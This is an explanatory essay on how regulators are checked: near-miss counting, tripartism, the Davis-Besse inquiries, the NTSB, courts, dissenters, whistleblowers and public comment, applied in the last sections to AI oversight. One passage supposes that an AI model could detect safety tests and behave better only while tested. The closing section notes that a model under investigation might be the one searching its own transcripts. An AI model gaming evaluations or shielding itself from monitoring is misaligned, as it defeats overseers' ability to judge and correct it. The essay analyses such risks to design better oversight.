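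Counting all of a regulator's clients together barely helps the agency tell whether the regulator is strict or lenient. Because the precaution halves the risk at each plant, a strict regulator with ten clients has a 95% chance of a decade without an accident, and a lenient one with as many clients has a 90% chance. If the agency initially thinks a regulator is equally likely to be strict or lenient, then after ten years without an accident it should raise the probability that the regulator is strict from 50% to about 51%.

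Withdrawing a licence after any accident wouldn't solve the problem. The lenient regulator would have a 10% chance of losing its licence during the decade, far too low to deter it. The strict regulator would have a 5% chance of losing its licence through bad luck.

### Measuring something more common

The best reply is to measure events that happen more often than accidents. In the self-driving example, Hadfield and Clark suggest that private regulators could search the cars' data for behaviour that makes accidents more likely. A supervising agency could similarly count near misses, such as a valve that fails while a backup holds. If there are 500 near misses for every accident, the strict regulator's ten clients should have about 25 near misses in a decade and the lenient regulator's about 50, a difference that chance would rarely explain.

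However, companies and the regulators they pay would have a reason not to report near misses. If the lenient regulator recorded only 15 of its 50 near misses, it would look safer than the strict one. American aviation reduces this problem by having pilots and others send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. Near misses also have to resemble the disaster, because a record of everyday injuries, like the Deepwater Horizon's, is little help in estimating the risk of a blowout.

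Test results are the other substitute. Hadfield and Clark suggest that the supervising agency could audit random samples of a company's work or attack its systems to see whether the private regulator's safeguards hold. China already requires generative AI models to refuse at least 95% of the test questions they should refuse and no more than 5% of those they should answer. An agency could compare private regulators on a test like that within weeks.

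But a product can pass a test without being safe, and competition would reward whichever private regulator helped its clients pass at the lowest cost. Clark and Hadfield mention carmakers whose software detected emissions tests and made the car run more cleanly during them. An AI model could likewise detect a safety test and behave more safely until it was over. The supervising agency would therefore need secret tests, like those Hassabis proposes, and experts who could keep inventing new ones. Clark and Hadfield accept that government would still need more technical staff.

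Hadfield and Clark argue that the government agency's job would be easier because it might oversee five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies. That could be true where many businesses use AI, as in hiring or banking. But only a handful of companies build frontier models, and Hadfield and Clark concede that two or three developers couldn't support a competitive market for private regulators. If six developers shared three regulators, each regulator would have two clients on average and could lose half its income by offending one of them. The agency might find it simpler to inspect the six developers itself.

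## Who checks the regulator

In a regulatory market, private regulators check the companies and a government agency checks the private regulators. Someone still has to check the agency. If Congress appoints an inspector to do it, someone has to check the inspector, and so on without end.

### Guards in a circle

The economist Hurwicz (2007) took the question in the title of his Nobel Prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, from the Roman poet Juvenal, who doubted that husbands could trust the guards they set over their wives. Economists often describe an institution by its legal moves, such as an inspector's choice between passing a plant and failing it. Hurwicz added the illegal moves, such as passing the plant for a bribe. Enforcement works when the illegal moves are less attractive than the legal ones. If only another guard can ensure this, and every guard can be bribed, enforcement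 needs an infinite number of guards.

Hurwicz saw several solutions. Some devices need no guard, like the spikes that slash the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit. Hurwicz also thought that a few people, whom he called "intervenors", stay honest without supervision. Voters can act as the top guardians by removing officials who tolerate corruption. Ambition can also help. In one of his examples, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until judicial officials who hoped for promotion set up a sting.

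The guards can also form a circle. With three guards, the first protects a treasure and watches the third, the second watches the first, and the third watches the second. Hurwicz says this works if watching a guard makes that guard honest, which is a big assumption. Suppose a guard stays honest only if the guard watching is honest too. Three guards who start out honest will then stay that way, but three corrupt ones will remain corrupt until an outsider or an intervenor breaks the pattern.

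*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) proposes a circle of checks for real regulators, called tripartism. A public-interest group gets all the information the regulator has, a seat at its negotiations with the company, and the same power to take the company to court. If the regulator lets a dangerous plant off, the group can prosecute, so a company that wanted to buy leniency would have to win over both. Other groups compete to replace any group that sells out, and the regulator and the company both have a strong incentive to expose a group that lies.

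Ayres and Braithwaite wanted a third party because the conditions that help inspectors and managers cooperate also help them collude. An inspector who has wide discretion and visits the same plant for years can agree with its manager to make sensible repairs or to ignore the faults. Rotating inspectors and limiting their discretion make both kinds of agreement harder. Ayres and Braithwaite also argue that some capture is desirable. An example might be an agency letting a company reach the same level of safety more cheaply than the rules allow.

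American environmental law contains a weaker version of this. Under the Clean Water Act, citizens harmed by pollution can sue the polluter if the government doesn't act after 60 days' notice, and can sue the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for neglecting a mandatory duty. But they have no right to take part in negotiations or see confidential files. Braithwaite (2005) sees a larger role for citizens' groups in developing countries, where the state may be too weak to regulate alone, and suggests paying people who prosecute successfully.

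*Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of the book, objects that interest groups influence regulation in too many subtle ways for this remedy to work. A group may gain from frightening people if it depends on donations, or from reassuring them if it takes the industry's money. The circle also fails if everyone in it shares an interest. For example, residents of a town whose economy depends on a nuclear plant may want it to stay open as much as its owner does.

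A shared blind spot has the same effect without any dishonesty. Suppose a company, an agency and a citizens' group each miss one serious fault in ten. If they miss faults independently, only one fault in a thousand gets past all three. But if half the faults each one misses are of a kind none of them knows to look for, about one in twenty gets past all three. A fourth checker with the same training would hardly lower that rate.

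### The hole at Davis-Besse

Many American agencies have an inspector general, who can read the agency's files, question its staff and report to Congress. The inspector general of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) investigated how the agency handled Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio that came close to a serious accident.

By the spring of 2001, operators at several reactors had found cracks in the metal tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. A crack that ran all the way round could let a tube shoot out and cooling water escape. In August the NRC asked the twelve plants most at risk to inspect their tubes by 31 December or justify waiting. Ten complied and an eleventh got a 19-day extension. FirstEnergy, which ran the twelfth, Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor at the end of March, although inspections at all six reactors of the same make had found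 cracks.

NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant, and the agency's lawyers raised no legal objection. On 28 November, FirstEnergy formally offered to shut it down on 16 February and take extra precautions until then. Staff met for several hours and voted twice. In the first vote, three people supported going ahead with the order. A manager then asked only whether a serious accident was likely before 16 February, and everyone agreed it wasn't. None of the three filed a formal dissent, and the NRC dropped the order. In March 2002, workers discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through the six-inch steel of the reactor's lid. Only a lining about three-eighths of an inch thick was holding in the reactor's water.

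A complaint from the Union of Concerned Scientists prompted the inquiry. The NRC's Office of the Inspector General (2002), in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head*, concluded that a desire to save FirstEnergy money had largely driven the delay. Staff also seemed to want absolute proof of danger before closing a plant, although they could legally act whenever they lacked reasonable assurance of safety. The investigators found no record of who attended the staff meeting and no analysis from the time of how much the precautions would help. One senior official linked the agency's reluctance to act to the burden of litigation. Yet FirstEnergy's president had told the NRC that the company would close the plant voluntarily if the staff still thought it unsafe, and he told the investigators that a telephone call would have been enough.

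In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (2003), NRC chairman Richard Meserve replied on behalf of all five commissioners. He accepted part of one finding, that staff should have documented their reasons sooner, and called the other four "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". The agency then sent his letter to journalists with its *Notice to Editors* (2003). Meserve's best argument was that the cracks turned out to be no worse than the staff had predicted, and that nobody involved in the decision knew about the corrosion. That is a fair defence of the prediction, but inspections also find problems that nobody predicted, so delaying one carries a risk that the staff's estimate left out.

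GAO, Congress's auditor, mostly sided with the inspector general. Its *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) concluded that the NRC's process for allowing the delay "lacks credibility". The NRC's estimate of the risk was too low, and even that estimate was above the level the NRC generally accepts. Inspectors at the plant had seen signs of leaks and corrosion without recognising their importance, and the NRC had inspected less because it considered FirstEnergy a good performer. NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, published a critique of the NRC based on the agency's own briefing papers and risk guidelines.

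The NRC rejected two of GAO's five recommendations, including one to write guidance on when to shut down a plant. In its reply to GAO, the NRC (2004) stressed that it must rely heavily on companies for complete and accurate information. It later fined FirstEnergy more than $5 million (NRC, *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*).

An inspector general can therefore expose a bad decision but can't reverse it or make the agency agree it was bad. The job is also insecure. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025, including the one at the Department of Health and Human Services, whose office had investigated the failed coronavirus test. More independence might not have exposed the corrosion at Davis-Besse, either. FirstEnergy and the NRC spent months arguing about cracks, while corrosion, in one NRC engineer's words, "was not on the radar screen".

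### Investigators who regulate nobody

Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 1967 within the Department of Transportation, which also contains the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In 1974 Congress made the board completely independent so that it could judge the department's oversight without a conflict of interest, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)*. The board doesn't write rules or certify aircraft, so it has no approval of its own to defend when an aircraft crashes.

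On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB blamed the FAA for placing a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, and for failing to review the route regularly or act on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision. The board issued 50 recommendations, according to the aviation news service AIN (2026). Its chairwoman presented the findings to the Senate in February 2026, in testimony published as *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026).

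The FAA had plenty of warning, but records of near misses help only if somebody examines them and acts. Investigators counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and an airliner near the airport came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

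The department must answer the NTSB's recommendations within 90 days, but it can refuse them. The board borrows experts from manufacturers and the FAA during investigations because it can't employ specialists in every aircraft. It excludes these experts from its deliberations on the cause, but they may still influence which evidence it looks for.

### Six days in Tokyo

Foreign reviewers are less likely than local ones to share a regulator's friends or politics. A government can invite the International Atomic Energy Agency to send a team of experts from other countries' nuclear regulators to review its own. In June 2007 such a team spent six days in Tokyo. It concluded that Japan had a comprehensive legal framework for nuclear safety. The nuclear safety agency belonged to the same ministry as the bureau promoting nuclear power, but the team judged the agency independent of the bureau in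 practice and said the law could make this clearer.

The reviewers missed the danger at Fukushima, which the agency had known about since the previous year. They reviewed how the agency was organised and how it worked, mostly from its own documents and interviews with its staff, so they had little chance of discovering that a tsunami could cut off one plant's electricity. Japan could also cite their report as evidence that its system met international standards.

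A foreign team could do better by choosing one plant and one hazard, then following the file from the first warning to the regulator's decision. The team would still need an invitation. Reviewers may also soften their criticism of a regulator whose staff might later review them, and engineers from different countries who trained in the same methods can miss the same problems.

### Courts

American courts can overturn an agency's decision if it breaks the law or the agency can't give good reasons for it. For forty years, courts also accepted any reasonable interpretation an agency gave to an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a case in which herring fishing companies objected to paying for observers the government wanted on their boats. Judges now decide for themselves what the law means, which gives them more power over agencies.

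This makes it harder for an agency to stretch its powers, but also riskier for it to apply an old law to a new danger. The NRC will probably lose less freedom than most agencies, because the Atomic Energy Act gives it unusually broad discretion. An agency that tried to control frontier AI under a consumer protection law from the last century would be much more exposed to legal challenges.

Courts also tend to be better at checking regulators that are too cautious than those that are too lax. A company that receives a closure order can sue at once, but neighbours who want an order usually can't force the agency to issue one. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row asked the courts to make the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) act against the drugs used in lethal injections. The Supreme Court held that courts should not normally review an agency's refusal to enforce the law.

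Courts have more power when an agency repeals a rule, because the agency then has to explain why. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against the Reagan administration for scrapping a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts without adequate reasons. Car insurers had brought the case because they paid for the injuries, which shows that those who profit from safety can be a useful check on a lax regulator.

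Victims can sometimes sue the regulator for compensation. Kevan Berkovitz was two months old when an oral polio vaccine gave him polio in 1979. His family alleged that the government had licensed the vaccine without receiving test data that its own rules required, and had released a batch that failed its standards. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court unanimously let the case continue. The law protects officials' policy judgements from such lawsuits, but the protection doesn't apply when an official ignores a specific, compulsory rule, because such a rule leaves no room for judgement.

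Suits like this work only when a regulator has broken a clear rule. The NRC's decision to let Davis-Besse run for six more weeks was probably the kind of judgement the law protects from lawsuits. An agency that fears being sued can also make its own rules vaguer. And the Treasury normally pays the damages, so neither the official nor the agency loses much money.

### Dissent inside the agency

At Davis-Besse, three people had doubts and none put them on the record. *Regulatory Contrarians* (Brett McDonnell and Daniel Schwarcz, 2011) proposes making dissent somebody's job. A contrarian works alongside an agency but is independent of it, studies what it may be getting wrong, and has influence but no power to make rules. The National Taxpayer Advocate has a similar role at America's tax agency, and sends Congress an annual report that neither the agency nor the Treasury can review first.

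A contrarian whose job is to disagree has less to fear from doing so, but colleagues may stop listening. Experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that someone playing devil's advocate stimulated less original thinking than someone who really disagreed. Agencies should therefore appoint people with a record of unpopular opinions. An agency can also limit what its critics see. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's committee of outside reactor experts had done similar work for decades before the agency narrowed the committee's role in November 2026.

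A regulator's staff need protection if they speak up. In November 2004 David Graham, a drug safety officer at the FDA, told the Senate that his superiors had pressed him to change his conclusions about the heart risks of Vioxx, a painkiller. Graham kept his job, but his testimony came too late to prevent the failure it exposed. Millions of people had taken Vioxx, and Merck, its maker, had already withdrawn it.

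Rewarding whistleblowers can make it harder for a company to buy silence. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays them 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. At those rates, an engineer at the example company could earn at least $10 million by reporting the missing precaution, which carries a $100 million fine. Bribing the inspector would then help the company little, because it would also have to keep every employee who knew quiet.

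Limits on the jobs officials can take after leaving government make favours to officials less valuable, but American limits are narrow. A former federal official can never represent a company before the government on a specific dispute or contract that the official worked on, but can often advise the company behind the scenes. An airline must wait two years before using an inspector who recently oversaw it as its representative to the FAA, but it can give the inspector a different job in the meantime.

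### Public comments on AI rules

American agencies must usually publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before making it final. This gives outsiders a chance to correct an agency that has heard only from the industry. But companies can submit so much technical material that they dominate the discussion, which the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls "information capture".

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 2,664 comments on 40 American government consultations about AI. Businesses submitted the most comments (709), but universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did in comments of equal length. Commenters often cited their own organisation's work, and just 38 commenters, including 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses,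 accounted for 55% of these self-citations.

The study therefore gives little support to the fear that businesses overwhelm AI consultations with technical evidence. It didn't measure how comments affected rules, so it doesn't show whether businesses get the rules they want. A comment with many citations may also still be one-sided. The sample excludes 10,452 submissions shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals.

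The earlier research that Tran and colleagues review is less reassuring. The first studies found little sign that businesses had too much influence, but later ones with more data found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had too much. Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love thinks agencies discuss comments partly to protect themselves in court. These discussions still have some value, because an agency that has to answer an objection in writing leaves evidence for a judge. The NRC's staff failed to do this after their meeting about Davis-Besse.

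### What checking costs

One way to prevent favouritism is to take away inspectors' discretion, and Gujarat's pollution board tested what is lost by doing so. J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* reports that the board gave 481 plants extra inspections and left 479 under its usual system. The board had to assign the extra inspections at random, and they brought a plant up to the legal minimum, about three a year on average.

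*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) found that doubling the inspections only slightly improved compliance. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the ones inspectors chose. When the board used its own judgement, it visited half the plants less than once a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest could get ten visits. In the researchers' model, inspections the board chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number chosen at random.

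The threefold difference comes from a simulation, not directly from the experiment, and the board had poor information about pollution. But the difference suggests that forbidding inspectors to choose which plants to visit would protect against corruption only by giving up much of the reduction in pollution. A compromise is to choose a few visits at random. If inspectors choose 90 of every 100 visits and the other ten are random, the reduction in pollution is only about 7% smaller in the model. The random visits would also show whether inspectors were avoiding dirty plants whose owners they liked.

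Reviewing a rule before it takes effect can cost much more. Suppose a new rule would make forty companies like the example company take the precaution, for a net benefit to society of $1.6 billion a year. A six-month delay for review would lose $800 million of that. If one such rule in ten contains a mistake that the review would catch, the review is worthwhile only if the mistake would cost more than $7.2 billion. Letting the rule take effect during the review would avoid most of the loss. Approvals are different, because a dangerous reactor or medicine that is already in use can do harm before the review ends.

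Companies can exploit these delays. The example company saves $9.5 million for every year it postpones the precaution. If a lawsuit costs $2 million a year and delays the rule for three years, the company gains $22.5 million even if it loses the case, while society loses $120 million of protection. The company can also delay the rule by requesting more studies, longer hearings or another round of comments. Congress's auditors found in 2012 that the federal workplace safety agency took more than seven years on average to issue a standard.

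Asbestos shows how long a delay can last. After ten years of work, the EPA banned most products containing it in 1989. Industry sued, and in 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban because the EPA hadn't shown that milder measures wouldn't be enough. The judges had a point about some products, for which the ban would have cost $30 million or more per life saved. But it took the EPA until 2024 to ban the one type of asbestos that companies still imported. Fear of such defeats can also make officials timid. This apparently happened at Davis-Besse, even though FirstEnergy was willing to close the plant.

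### Checking private regulators and AI regulators

Most of these checks apply automatically only to government. A private regulator has no inspector general, doesn't have to invite public comments and can usually keep its files secret. Victims may find a private regulator easier to sue than a government agency, and in 2021 a French appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent over the PIP breast implants. But American courts give the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) immunity from damages when it acts as a regulator. Government can supply the missing checks through the law or the regulator's licence. For example, it requires FINRA's proposed rules to go through public comment at the SEC.

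For AI, a check also has to work when the evidence is secret and the technology changes within months.

| Check | What it needs to cover a private regulator | With secret evidence | With fast-changing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | Access written into the licence | Works, given security clearance | Works if access is permanent |
| Accident investigator | Legal power to demand its records | Can publish causes without the details | Only after harm or a near miss |
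| Foreign reviewers | An invitation or a treaty | Difficult, since governments guard secrets | Works if they test models themselves |
| Courts | A right to sue, without immunity | Judges can read sealed evidence | Usually too slow for a single model |
| Appointed dissenter | A post the private regulator can't abolish | Works from inside | Works |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for its staff | Need someone cleared to hear them | Works |
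| Public comment | A duty to publish proposed rules | Mostly fails | Suits general rules, not single releases |

When evidence must stay secret, insiders are better placed than outsiders to check a regulator. METR could tell the public that Anthropic had removed important evidence from its review, but not what the evidence was. An inspector general with security clearance could read such evidence and report to a congressional committee in private. The public would then have to trust the committee, so an agency should also publish how often its inspector or dissenter objected and how often the agency went ahead anyway. Those numbers would reveal little to a rival developer.

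Whistleblowers need a safe way to report confidential information. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities. An employee of a private testing company, or of the agency supervising it, might have different protection or none. Congress could give all three groups the same protection and name one office to receive their reports, preferably outside the agency that approved the model.

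An AI accident investigator would have one advantage over the NTSB, because developers can record almost everything a model does. But developers may delete the records or search them badly. Anthropic, for example, missed transcripts containing a fourth break-in when it searched its records. Developers and their regulators would have to keep their records for a fixed period and give them to the investigator after a serious incident or near miss. The investigator could then examine both what the model did and why the regulator had approved it.

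People will probably use AI to search those records, since nobody can read hundreds of millions of transcripts. If the developer, the regulator and the investigator all rely on the same model, they are likely to miss the same things. That model may also be the one under investigation. Models from different developers would help, though similar training could give them some of the same weaknesses. The investigator should also have people read a random sample of the transcripts, including some that every model marked as harmless.
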